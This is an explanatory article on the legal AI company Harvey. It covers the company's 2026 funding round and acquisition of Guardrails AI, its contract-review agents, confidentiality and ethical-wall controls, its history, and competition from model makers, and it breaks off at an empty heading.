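# Harvey's $550 million funding round and purchase of Guardrails AI, September 2026

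## What Harvey announced on 9 September 2026

Harvey sells artificial intelligence software to law firms and the legal departments of large companies. On 9 September 2026, it announced that it had raised $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (some press reports gave $15.6 billion). The same day, it announced that it had bought Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company that makes tools for testing and constraining AI systems that work through long tasks on their own.

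Harvey says 80% of the Am Law 100, the largest American law firms by revenue, use its software. It also sells to companies' in-house legal teams, and says those customers include five of the Fortune 10. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer who reports on legal technology, put the total number of customers at more than 3,000, based on a post by Harvey's co-founder and chief executive, Winston Weinberg. These figures are counts of organisations, not individual users, so they are a better guide to how widely Harvey has sold its software than to how much lawyers use it.

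Many law firms bill by the hour, so software that shortens their work can also reduce their fees, while in-house teams keep the time they save. For this reason, Sebastian Duesterhoeft of Lightspeed, one of the round's two lead investors, expects more from corporate legal departments, according to The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*.

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company has in force at a given moment. A customer that signs up in September at $10,000 a month adds $120,000 to ARR that day, though it has paid almost nothing yet. Weinberg said Harvey had passed $400 million in ARR, but because the company is growing so fast, the revenue it booked over the past year will be a good deal lower.

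A post-money valuation is what a whole company, including the money just invested, would be worth at the price investors paid for its new shares. If investors pay $10 million for a tenth of a company, its post-money valuation is $100 million, even though nobody has paid, or necessarily offered, that much for the whole company.

### A contract review, from the request to the memo

When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the target's contracts before the deal closes. Among other things, they look for change-of-control clauses, which may let the other party to a contract cancel it, or require the buyer to get its consent, when the target changes owners. *Mergers and Restrictions on Assignments by “Operation of Law”*, a note by the law firm Weil prompted by a Delaware court decision, lists finding out which important contracts need that consent among the most fundamental parts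 of the review.

The form of the purchase also affects which contract clauses apply. Potomac Law's *Change of Control Problem Nobody Owns in M&A Until It's Too Late* explains that a buyer of assets takes over contracts by assignment, which typically triggers any clause against assignment. If the buyer purchases shares, the contracts stay with the same legal entity, so those clauses generally don't apply and the lawyers have to look for clauses about a change of owner instead.

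Harvey published a task of this kind in May 2026, as part of a public test for legal AI. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the fictional purchase of all the equity in Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. A partner sends a junior lawyer a short note asking for a review of the data room (the online folder where a seller puts its papers), an assessment of the change-of-control risks, recommended next steps and a draft memo for the deal team and the board.

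The data room holds eight material contracts, along with papers that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. A public copy of what appears to be the same task, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, comes with nineteen Word files, including two credit agreements, a lease and an employment agreement. The note doesn't identify the relevant files. One licence stops being exclusive after a change of control, which a buyer would want to know before agreeing on a price. The agreements also define "change of control" inconsistently, so a reviewer has to compare them as well as read each one correctly.

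With a chat assistant, the lawyer would ask about one contract at a time and paste each answer into a draft. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search and file editing. The lawyer can give it the partner's note unchanged, and it returns the memo.

Before starting work, Harvey's agent shows the lawyer the steps it proposes and asks about anything ambiguous in the request, and the lawyer can change the scope (Harvey, *How AI Agents are Changing the Way Lawyers do Legal Work*, 2026). The agent then searches the deal documents and, if needed, legal databases or the web. As it works, it logs minor decisions for later inspection and pauses to ask when a choice would materially change the direction of the work (Ingraham, *Two Types of Legal Work. One Agentic Platform*, 2026).

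Harvey's *How AI is Changing Data Room Due Diligence in M&A* (2026) gives a timetable of about five days for the whole exercise on a live deal. On the first day the team uploads the data room to Vault, Harvey's document store, which holds up to 100,000 files. Over the next two days the software extracts the change-of-control clauses and other key terms from every contract into a table, with each entry linked to its source passage. Senior lawyers then check each finding against the cited passage and confirm or reclassify it. The team uses the confirmed findings to write its report for the client. For Crestview, the report contains an executive summary, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for every risk and advice on how to reduce it. By the fifth day the lawyers are turning those risks into demands on the seller, such as a warranty or a lower price.

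Harvey says this review traditionally takes two to three weeks. The savings its customers report vary widely. Harvey's *The Practical Guide to AI-Powered Due Diligence for M&A Professionals* (2026) reports that the law firm GSK Stockmann saved 15–20% of the time on standard reviews and up to 75% when the documents had not been organised beforehand. Harvey chose these examples and sells the product, so the lower range looks like the safer estimate for an ordinary deal.

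The lawyers' checking can also miss errors. Harvey's *Turn Days of Review Into Minutes* advertises 96% accuracy in extracting key terms. If that figure is right, a table of five clause types across eight contracts, or forty entries, would still contain one or two mistakes. A lawyer who opens every cited passage will catch a clause that the software misread, but not one that it missed, because a missed clause has no citation. Somebody has to go back to the contract to find it.

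### What the software consists of

Other companies' models do most of this reading and writing. In May 2026 Harvey's help pages listed general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Harvey's software choosing among them unless the customer preferred to choose. On Harvey's own test of legal answers, the five newest models on that list scored between 87.6% and 91.7%. With scores that close, Harvey has little reason to depend on any one of them for this sort of question, but rivals can pay to use the same models.

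People therefore often dismiss Harvey as an overvalued "ChatGPT wrapper", as Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins report in *Harvey's strategic evolution* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026). Roberts and Wilkins disagree, though they admit that neither of them has tried the product. They base their view on what Harvey has put around the models, especially the security and the links to law firms' own systems.

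A harness is the software that turns a general model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and files, and running its steps. In Harvey's version, one model acts as what the company calls a "Partner". When asked for a client alert on the EU's AI Act, it writes the questions the alert must answer, a plan for answering them and an outline. Other models carry out the parts of the plan, and the "Partner" model combines their results. A single request can involve dozens or even hundreds of such steps.

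Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026) describes an experiment by Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, that shows how much a harness matters. An agent attempted twelve legal tasks, and a model graded each attempt against a detailed checklist and wrote comments. A coding agent then sorted the failures, chose a change to the harness that might help, made the change and ran the task again. The additions included a playbook for reviewing several documents together and a check on the finished work before a run could end. The average score rose from 40.8% to 87.7%, and scores improved on all twelve tasks.

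That is a large gain from the harness alone. But the coding agent had seen the grader's comments on the same tasks used for the final score, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on new tasks. Harvey warned that the result does not generalise to all legal work.

The other way to improve an agent is to change the model. Post-training is further training of an existing model to improve it at chosen tasks. It is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Harvey made its first model, Tenet, by taking Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and post-training it on legal documents (SiliconANGLE, *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams*, 2026).

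A Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Writeup*, shows the difference between the two methods. The students first wrote a harness that took a small model through legal work in a fixed order, with a step for repairing mistakes. They then tried to train the model to follow the same procedure without the harness.

Neither method gives a model a particular firm's knowledge. A general model can recognise a change-of-control clause, but it has no record of the wording a firm accepted for a particular client last year. To provide that information, Harvey connects to the systems where firms keep their files, such as iManage and SharePoint, and lets firms store templates, earlier agreements and negotiating rules for its agents to use. Firms can also build their own agents that follow the firm's methods each time. Harvey's *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment* presents this as a way for a firm to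 put its own expertise into the software.

### Confidentiality and professional duty

The same connection makes lawyers nervous. When the software company 8am asked law firms what was slowing their use of AI, 46% named data security as a significant barrier, 42% ethical issues and 39% a lack of trust in the results, according to the D.C. Bar.

The American Bar Association (ABA) advised in a formal opinion in July 2024 that a lawyer's duty to protect client information extends to AI tools. According to LawSites' summary, *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers must judge the risk of disclosure before they put anything into such a tool. Sometimes they need the client's informed consent, particularly if the tool learns from its inputs.

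Harvey passes these demands down to the companies that supply its models. Suppliers may not store customers' data, have people review it or train on it, according to Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs*. Anthropic's Fable 5, though a strong model, did not meet these terms. Anthropic required that it keep everything the model processed for 30 days, to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, and it allowed human review of flagged material. Harvey let each customer's administrators decide whether to use the model, according to its *Extended AI Features*. Anthropic has since relaxed the requirement for some business customers.

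Harvey guarantees by contract that it never uses customer data to train models, but The Next Web reports that it fine-tunes models on historical documents that law firms provide. Both can be true if a firm provides the files for that purpose under a separate agreement. Even then, the files contain clients' confidential information, and by the ABA's reasoning the firm might have to ask those clients for permission first.

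A law firm also has to keep clients' secrets from some of its own lawyers. One group of lawyers may advise the buyer in a takeover while another advises a competitor of the company for sale. The firm separates the two groups with an ethical wall, a set of procedures that stops confidential information from passing between them. If the wall fails, a court can disqualify the entire firm from the case, and clients can sue.

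Harvey's other co-founder, Gabe Pereyra, called these barriers "the most important unsolved problem in legal AI" in *Agents and Ethical Walls* (March 2026). He had a product to sell, but his reasoning holds up. An agent chooses which documents to open, and opening one from behind a wall is a breach even if no lawyer ever sees the result. It may also carry a fact from one client's work into another's, because it keeps notes between sessions. And it can read hundreds of documents in minutes, far more than a supervising lawyer can follow.

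Pereyra proposes confining each agent to a single matter, meaning one client's case or deal, and having it skip any document whose status it can't confirm. Pereyra accepts that the work may then be less complete. In July 2026 Harvey released a version of this for general use. It blocks access in doubtful cases and copies a firm's walls from Intapp, whose software enforces them at over 70% of the Am Law 100. The protection is only as good as the firm's records. Walls recorded in a spreadsheet or an email can't carry over, and a document filed under the wrong client may still look permissible.

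Lawyers are responsible for what their AI agents do. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* holds that AI neither adds to lawyers' duties nor removes any. California's bar replaced its 2023 guidance with a version that also covers agents, and Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* lists supervision among the duties that AI may not displace. Supervising a junior lawyer partly means knowing from experience what mistakes that person tends to make. A firm has to learn this about an agent some other way. When Harvey bought Guardrails AI, Weinberg said that every firm asks "how do you know what it will do?" before letting an agent near client work.

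## 2022 to 2025: from a test on legal questions to an $8 billion company

### A hundred questions from Reddit

In 2022 Winston Weinberg was a first-year litigation associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers. His roommate, Gabe Pereyra, worked on large language models at Meta and had done research at DeepMind and Google Brain. Pereyra was talking with friends about ideas for a general AI assistant when Weinberg suggested building one for lawyers, as the two recalled in LawSites' *Harvey Cofounders Answer Tough Questions in Reddit AMA* (2025).

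They tested the idea on 100 questions about landlords and tenants from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems. They had GPT-3, a model OpenAI had already made public, answer the questions. According to Contrary Research, they used prompts that made the model reason step by step, then gave the answers to three landlord-tenant attorneys without telling them AI was involved. In OpenAI's *Harvey*, a profile of the company, Weinberg says the attorneys would have sent 86 of the 100 answers to a client without editing them.

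Pereyra gave a slightly different account in Masters of Scale's *How Harvey is reinventing legal work*. He put the share at 80 to 85% and named the models as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though OpenAI showed the pair GPT-4 only after they had got in touch. Either way, the test measured whether an answer looked good enough to send, so a fluent answer with a wrong deadline might pass. Tenants' questions are also very different from the work of the firms Harvey later sold to. Pereyra says general models are good at checking a lease but can't handle a large acquisition.

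The founders emailed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its general counsel at the time, Jason Kwon. *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they included Kwon because a lawyer could tell how good the answers were. They met OpenAI's leadership on 4 July 2022, and OpenAI's start-up fund then led a $5 million seed round, Harvey's first outside money, when the company had no customers. LawSites' *The Strange Case of the Two Legal AI Companies Named Harvey* (2023) dates the public announcement to November.

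Harvey also got early access to GPT-4. Pereyra says in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *The Models Are the Product* (2025) that this came about six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though it was five months at most if access followed the July meeting. People were advising the founders to focus on one narrow task, such as drafting non-disclosure agreements. But when the founders showed GPT-4 to lawyers, it could do part of almost every task the lawyers tried, so the founders built a general assistant instead.

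### The rollout at Allen & Overy

New software companies often start with individuals or small businesses, but Pereyra wanted to start with the largest law firms because the models made mistakes and these firms already had people to catch them. A more senior associate and then a partner review a junior lawyer's draft, and they could check the model's work in the same way. Weinberg gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How AI Breakout Harvey is Transforming Legal Services, with CEO Winston Weinberg*. Large companies had no reason to trust a start-up, but they might come to trust one that their own law firms used.

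David Wakeling, a senior partner at Allen & Overy who also worked on its technology, gave Harvey's founders an opportunity. The firm, one of the largest in the world, began a trial of Harvey in November 2022. On 15 February 2023 it announced in *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023) that it was making the software available to more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices, and that a lawyer had to review the output carefully. The founders told LawSites that the firm had used Harvey in 50 languages and 250 practice areas (*As Allen & Overy Deploys GPT-Based Legal App Harvey Firmwide*, 2023).

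During the trial, about 3,500 lawyers asked Harvey around 40,000 questions over about three months, an average of roughly one a week each. Some lawyers may have used it heavily, but most can't yet have been using it every day.

The announcement mattered more to Harvey than Allen & Overy's use of the software did. Greg Lambert, who interviewed Pereyra for 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, says large law firms race for second place because none wants to be the first to try a new technology. Once Allen & Overy had gone first, others could follow. The accounting firm PwC signed up in March 2023 for its 4,000 legal professionals, and the London law firm Macfarlanes adopted the software in September after a pilot.

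Weinberg won over individual lawyers by demonstrating Harvey on their own work. He would download a litigator's latest brief from PACER, the public database of US federal court filings, and have Harvey draft the counter-arguments while the litigator watched. This was risky, since litigators read every word and would have spotted an invented case at once. He tried the same with deal lawyers, using companies' filings with the US securities regulator, but it didn't work as well.

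### Why security mattered to sales

A lawyer who liked the demonstration might still not be allowed to use the product. Pereyra says that when Harvey started, banks were writing to their law firms asking them not to use generative AI. Firms also wanted to know whether client data would go to the companies that made the models, and whether they could have their own computing capacity.

Harvey met these problems early, in its work with Allen & Overy. Roberts and Wilkins, in their essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, say the company responded by investing in isolated computing environments, administrator controls and the separation of different clients' work. They see this investment as a competitive advantage as well as a cost, because law firms won't adopt a product without these protections. They quote Marc Andrusko of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as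 saying, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey," but his firm is an investor in Harvey, so he isn't a neutral judge.

In December 2025 Weinberg gave three main reasons for the company's growth: security, features for very specific kinds of legal work, and connections to the systems lawyers already used. Neither he nor Andrusko says how many sales the company won because of security. But the banks' letters make the claim about security easy to believe, since a firm could hardly use a tool on a client's work after the client had asked it not to. Pereyra says many banks have since changed their minds and now ask their law firms to use generative AI.

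### A model trained on American case law

Harvey's first big technical project was legal research, which involves looking for earlier court decisions that support an argument. The company began with two standard methods, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation. Fine-tuning meant a modest amount of extra training through the model maker's public service. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. Weinberg said retrieval alone could answer simple questions in a field the lawyer didn't know, but that this wasn't much use to most attorneys. They needed "ammo" for an argument, which is much harder to find.

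Harvey and OpenAI trained a custom model. They started with Delaware court decisions, then added the rest of US case law, about 10 billion tokens in all. A token is a word or part of one, so this is roughly 7 billion words. According to LawSites' *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024), the work included pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text, and post-training.

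Court decisions had the advantage of being public. Law firms' own documents would have taught the model more about how lawyers work, but Weinberg said that training one model on all of a firm's files would leak data.

The finished system also had its own search engine for cases. It took account of which decisions cited which, the facts of each case and the stage of the proceedings. Further checks looked for invented cases and for citations that didn't support the point they were attached to.

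Harvey showed lawyers at ten of the largest law firms answers from the custom model and GPT-4 side by side, and they preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in factual responses. Weinberg said the lawyers usually chose the custom answer because it was longer and more complete, but people can prefer an answer for its length alone. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4 could use the same search engine. If it couldn't, some of the improvement came from the search rather than the training.

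In May 2024 the founders planned to make this model the first product they sold beyond their early customers. Harvey was also building models for PwC that covered the tax law of individual countries, a project that Weinberg said could cost more than $5 million. Almost half of Harvey's 120 employees were lawyers. Many of them spent their time writing down how they had done particular tasks at their old firms, because no public source recorded this.

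### Why Harvey dropped it

General models caught up within about a year. Harvey had built a test of legal tasks called BigLaw Bench, and its *Introducing BigLaw Bench* reported that Harvey's own models produced 74% of a finished, expert-quality piece of work. The leading general models of 2024 scored about 60%. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a general model that works through a problem before answering. *Harvey is building legal agents and workflows with OpenAI o1* (Pereyra and Weinberg, 2024) reported substantial gains from o1 on the same test.

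On 13 May, Harvey (2025) announced that it was adding models from Anthropic and Google to those from OpenAI. Seven models, including three from companies other than OpenAI, now outscored the system Harvey had first tested less than a year before. Harvey said general models had become much better at basic legal reasoning, so it could adopt a new one with far less work. The change may have started earlier, as Goldman had listed Anthropic's Claude among the models Harvey used in February.

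No single model was best at everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at drafting but poor at preparing for trial, because it struggled with the rules on hearsay. Such weaknesses matter more when an agent works in several steps. If each of three steps gets 80% of the work right, only about half of the final work is right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). With several models available, Harvey could choose the best one for each step.

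The seven models ran inside Harvey's own software, which the company had adjusted to suit them, so their scores partly reflected that software. But Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models score about 90% without it, well above the 74% that Harvey's own models scored in 2024.

Harvey didn't mention the case law model in its May announcement, but Asplund (2025) writes in *Harvey at $150M ARR* that the new reasoning models forced the company to scrap its fine-tuned legal model. By June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant* (2025), only one feature still ran on a model that Harvey had built, a tiny image-recognition model that read crossed-out and inserted text in contracts.

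Pereyra later explained why in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital talk. He said general models were improving so fast that the next one soon had whatever abilities a company had gained by post-training the last. He had seen this risk at the time of the case law model, when he advised other founders to choose problems hard enough that better models wouldn't solve them "as a side effect".

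For case law, Harvey turned to LexisNexis, which owns one of the main legal databases and sells its own AI research tool. The two companies announced a partnership in June 2025. According to Asplund, Harvey passes questions to Lexis's AI and displays the answers, but has no right to train on the underlying cases. The founders said in December that Harvey decides which searches to run and uses the results to decide what to look for next. Both descriptions may be accurate. Either way, Harvey now depends on a competitor for material it once used to train its own model.

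A year later Harvey was training models again. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) describes a wider return to model training among legal technology companies, partly for data security and partly because agents seemed to benefit from training on specific work. Pereyra says open-weight models had become strong enough to be worth building on. This work led to Tenet, which Harvey presented in August 2026. The next general model could overtake Tenet just as quickly, though Harvey could then reuse its training tasks on a newer open-weight model.

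### The money raised by December 2025

Losing its first model did not visibly hurt Harvey's standing with investors. The company raised more money in 2025, the year it changed course, than in all previous years combined.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | ARR at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Seed | $5 million | OpenAI Startup Fund | Not disclosed | None |
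| April 2023 | Series A | $21 million | Sequoia Capital | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| December 2023 | Series B | $80 million | Elad Gil and Kleiner Perkins | $715 million | About $12 million (inferred) |
| July 2024 | Series C | $100 million | GV | $1.5 billion | Not disclosed |
| February 2025 | Series D | $300 million | Sequoia Capital | $3 billion | Over $50 million |
| June 2025 | Series E | $300 million | Kleiner Perkins and Coatue | $5 billion | $75 million (April) |
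| December 2025 | Series F | $160 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $8 billion | $150 million (November, estimate) |

The ARR for December 2023 is Asplund's estimate of $50 million for the end of 2024 divided by four, because Weinberg and Pereyra (2025) said in *Harvey Raises $300M Series D Led by Sequoia* that ARR had quadrupled during 2024. The last figure in the column is also Asplund's estimate. For February 2025, SiliconANGLE later gave a valuation of $2 billion, but the founders' announcement gives $3 billion.

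The seven rounds add up to $966 million. The Swedish investment firm EQT also invested shortly before the last round, but Harvey (2025) didn't give the amount when it announced that round on 4 December. Between December 2023 and December 2025 the valuation rose about elevenfold and ARR about twelvefold, so investors paid roughly the same price per dollar of ARR at both dates.

Revenue grew faster than Weinberg had forecast. In February 2025 he expected ARR to pass $100 million in about eight months, but it took around six. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Reaches $100m ARR + 42% of AmLaw 100* reported that Harvey had more than 500 customers by then, up from 235 at the end of 2024.

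Lawyers' actual use of the software was harder to judge. In December 2025 the founders took questions on Reddit, where they had found their first legal questions, and someone brought up a self-described former employee's claims that usage was low. Weinberg doubted that this person had ever worked at Harvey and said that daily users as a share of monthly users had risen 81% since 2023. But he gave no starting level, and the measure leaves out people who have a licence and never open the program. Pereyra said, more usefully, that 80 to 90% of users at some early customers were active each month, but he had picked those customers and they may not be typical.

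Weinberg defended the $8 billion valuation mainly by pointing to the size of the market. Legal technology accounted for about $30 billion a year, or 3% of the $1 trillion spent on legal services, and he expected that share to grow a great deal. Investors evidently agreed, valuing the company at $11 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026).

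## January to August 2026: an $11 billion valuation and competition from the model makers

On 25 March 2026, less than four months after its December round, Harvey (2026) announced that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $11 billion. Sequoia Capital and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, led the round. Sequoia had led two earlier rounds, and its partner Pat Grady said it was rare for the firm to lead three rounds for one company. Harvey had now raised nearly $1.2 billion, not counting EQT's investment.

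Every investor Harvey named already owned shares in it. Existing shareholders may know a company better than outsiders, but a higher price also raises the value of the shares they bought earlier. A new investor agreeing to the $11 billion valuation would have been better evidence for it.

Harvey said more than 100,000 lawyers at 1,300 organisations used its software. The customers included most of the Am Law 100, over 500 in-house teams and 50 asset management firms. They were running more than 25,000 custom agents, or about 19 per customer. Harvey didn't say how often anyone used them, so the total may include agents that firms rarely use.

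Harvey planned to spend the money on these agents and on its "legal engineers", who work with customers to build and improve them. A rival can't get that help by renting the same AI model. But the engineers' salaries make customers who need them more expensive to serve than those who need only the software.

In July, Harvey gained two new investors, Goldman Sachs Alternatives and JP Morgan's Growth Equity Partners, according to LawFuel's *HLegal AI Unicorn Harvey Lands Major Backing* (2026). They didn't disclose how much they invested or at what price, so it's unclear whether outsiders accepted the $11 billion valuation.

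### Anthropic's first legal plugin and the publishers' shares

By then the companies that supplied Harvey's models had begun selling to lawyers themselves. On 30 January, Anthropic released 11 open-source plugins for Claude Cowork, a desktop program in which its Claude models carry out office work. Each plugin is a package of instructions and software connections that prepares a model for one kind of job.

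One plugin, for in-house lawyers, checked contracts against a company's playbook, a written guide to the terms the company prefers and those it will accept. It also sorted incoming non-disclosure agreements, helped with compliance, and drafted briefings and standard replies, according to Wilbur's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* (2026).

The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 16%. RELX, the parent company of LexisNexis, fell 14%, and the publisher Wolters Kluwer fell 13%. LegalZoom dropped nearly 20%, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

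Analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* were surprised and pointed out that the plugin had nothing to do with legal research, the core of the legal business at Thomson Reuters and RELX. RELX earned only 10–13% of its operating profit from legal work but lost a larger share of its market value in one day, so investors must have been worried about its other businesses too.

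The shares had also been falling for a year. Indyk and Masoni's *Relx, Wolters Kluwer tumble on Claude legal plug-in* put RELX 43% below its February 2025 peak when it was down 7% on the day, so it had lost about 39% before that day's trading began.

Six months later, Thomson Reuters' customers hadn't left. On its August earnings call, Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that organic growth in its legal business, which excludes the effect of buying and selling companies, had risen from 9% to 10%. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that its shares were still down 15% for the year, while the main Toronto index was up 12%. Shareholders may have been worried about later years, which are hard to predict from one good quarter.

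Harvey's shares don't trade publicly, but seven weeks after the sell-off its investors valued it at over a third more than in December. They may have agreed with Morningstar that Harvey was one of the companies taking business from the publishers. But Anthropic aimed its plugin at in-house teams, which an investor in Harvey's September round later called Harvey's best source of growth.

### Bigger products from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

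On 12 May Anthropic released 12 more plugins, each for a different kind of legal work. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) describes one for corporate lawyers that covers much of the work in a purchase like Crestview's. It reviews the data room, then prepares disclosure schedules, board consents and a closing checklist. Another, for litigators, builds chronologies, prepares for depositions and drafts briefs. Lawyers start using each plugin by answering questions about their team's playbook, house style, tolerance for risk and approval requirements.

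Anthropic also released more than 20 connectors, which let Claude work with other companies' software. They cover the document systems iManage and NetDocuments, as well as Datasite, which hosts data rooms.

Microsoft added a narrower product, a Legal Agent, to Word on 30 April, at first only for American customers in its early-access programme. The agent compares a contract with a playbook clause by clause and suggests tracked changes. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, explains that rule-based code handles the edits, so the model doesn't have to write every revision directly. This helps preserve the formatting and any changes the other side has already made.

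Microsoft has since opened its legal tools to all commercial subscribers to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)* says the tools can review a contract only against a playbook, and advises users to raise one issue at a time. This is much narrower work than an agent would do if given a partner's note and a folder of nineteen files.

Google Cloud followed on 25 August with Gemini Enterprise for Legal, which drafts briefs, checks citations, reviews contracts, tracks new regulations and answers people's requests for the personal data a company holds on them. Google Cloud (2026) named four law firms as launch customers: Cleary, Freshfields, Weil, and Williams & Connolly. The product was still in preview, and ComplexDiscovery's *Google’s legal AI launch is narrower than its connector roster suggests* noted that Google gave no date for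 general release.

OpenAI, whose start-up fund had been Harvey's first investor, was slower. In June it released plugins for six other kinds of work in Codex, its agent for coding and office tasks. OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) listed a legal plugin as "coming soon". OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to lead its legal product, according to The Global Legal Post's *OpenAI hires Ironclad co-founder as tech giant moves into legaltech*. That product, Astra for Law, came out on 17 September, eight days after Harvey announced its next round.

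Anthropic and Microsoft put their legal tools into subscriptions that many customers already had. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's May release was open to existing paying Claude customers, and Microsoft's tools come with a commercial Copilot licence. Google published no price. A legal department that already paid for Claude or Copilot could therefore try the new tools at little extra cost, though some connectors link to products that need a separate subscription.

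### Is Harvey only a wrapper?

These releases strengthened the argument that Harvey is only a wrapper around models anyone can rent. On this view, customers will pay extra only for what Harvey adds, and each better model can make some of those additions unnecessary, as happened with the case law model.

Harvey's model suppliers were now building the same kinds of additions that Harvey made to their models. Anthropic was publishing open-source instructions for legal tasks, like those Harvey's own lawyers had written, and Claude could connect to iManage, as Harvey could.

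The models kept improving. In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reported that the company's own legal product ranked first on a version of Harvey's test for legal agents. The test ranks finished work and doesn't measure confidentiality or how well a product fits a firm's systems, which law firms also care about, but Harvey can hardly dismiss a test based on its own as irrelevant to legal work.

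In an essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, first published in April, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins reject the "wrapper" label but take the argument behind it seriously. They picture Harvey as a set of rings, with the original assistant at the centre and the security and controls that law firms demand around it. Harvey kept each part as it added the next. If they are right, a better model improves the assistant but doesn't replace the other things a firm needs before it can use AI on a client's files.

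They also suggest that people are so quick to dismiss the product because most of its critics have never seen it work. Anyone can try ChatGPT or Claude for $20 a month, but Harvey sells only to organisations. Roberts and Wilkins haven't seen it work either, and they "genuinely don't know" whether specialist legal companies can hold their position as the model makers go after the same customers. Their case is about Harvey's strategy and doesn't depend on how good the product is.

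Thomas Kurian (2026), Google Cloud's chief executive, agrees in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal* that general models are necessary but "nowhere near sufficient" for legal work. He says the difference comes from what surrounds the model, including connections to a firm's files and controls on access. Kurian had an interest in making this claim because he was selling those features, but it fits the experiment in which Harvey's agents improved greatly after changes to the harness alone.

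Even if Kurian is right and lawyers will always need a layer of software around the model, they could buy it from a company that makes the model, such as Google. Google says its product automatically follows a firm's ethical walls, keeps client data inside the firm's private part of the cloud and never trains its base models on customers' data. Roberts and Wilkins count these kinds of protection among Harvey's advantages.

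Harvey responded by making its software available inside its competitors' products. It had announced a partnership with Anthropic in February, and the connector released in May lets lawyers working in Claude ask Harvey legal questions or have it analyse documents stored in Vault. Google's product also has a connector to Harvey. Ambrogi's *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026) calls this a bet that companies like Harvey are better off inside Claude's "ecosystem" than outside it.

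The risk for Harvey is that lawyers get used to starting their work in another program. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Plans ‘Codex For Legal’* (2026) describes the competition as a battle over where lawyers "live", meaning the program they keep open all day. If that program is Claude, Harvey becomes one of many services it can call on, and a firm could replace Harvey without its lawyers having to learn a new program. Thomson Reuters seems to have seen the same danger. Reuters' *Anthropic expands Claude’s AI tools for law firms, lawyers* (2026) reports that the company said its connector doesn't replace its legal platform or give separate access to the content behind it.

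### What the sales figures show

Harvey's sales grew quickly after January, which suggests that Anthropic's cheap legal plugins had not made it unnecessary. ARR rose from an estimated $150 million in November 2025 to more than $400 million in September 2026. Harvey counted 1,300 customers in March and more than 3,000 in September, though some of the new ones may have come with companies it bought during the year. Most of the other new customers probably chose Harvey when Anthropic's plugins were already available.

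Customers also seem to have paid much more for Harvey than Claude would have cost them. Harvey doesn't publish its prices, but its revenue and user count give a rough range. In March it had about 100,000 users, and its ARR was presumably between the November and September figures. That works out to $1,500 to $4,000 a year per user, or about $125 to $330 a month. Claude's $20-a-month plan is for individuals, and a law firm would probably need a more expensive one, which would narrow the gap. Even so, customers were probably paying for something they didn't think they could get from a general assistant.

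Renewals would be a better test. A customer that decided in May to replace Harvey with Claude would still count towards ARR until its contract ran out. If many of Harvey's contracts last a year or more, the September figure includes customers that haven't yet had a chance to leave. Harvey's March announcement didn't include a renewal rate or the number of the 100,000 lawyers who used the software each week.

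Demand was also rising for almost everyone. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of companies' top lawyers said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. With the number of buyers nearly doubling in a year, Harvey and the model makers could all grow without taking customers from one another. Anthropic also says lawyers use Cowork more actively than any other group of office workers, but it doesn't say how many lawyers use it, so the claim can't be compared with Harvey's 100,000.

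At least one large law firm was buying directly from the model makers. Freshfields had gone "all-in" with Claude by May, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*, and it also has a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud. So a firm of that size doesn't need a company like Harvey to access the models. Freshfields may be unusual, since few firms can afford to develop their own tools with two model makers at once, but those that can are among the customers Harvey most wants.

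### Legora

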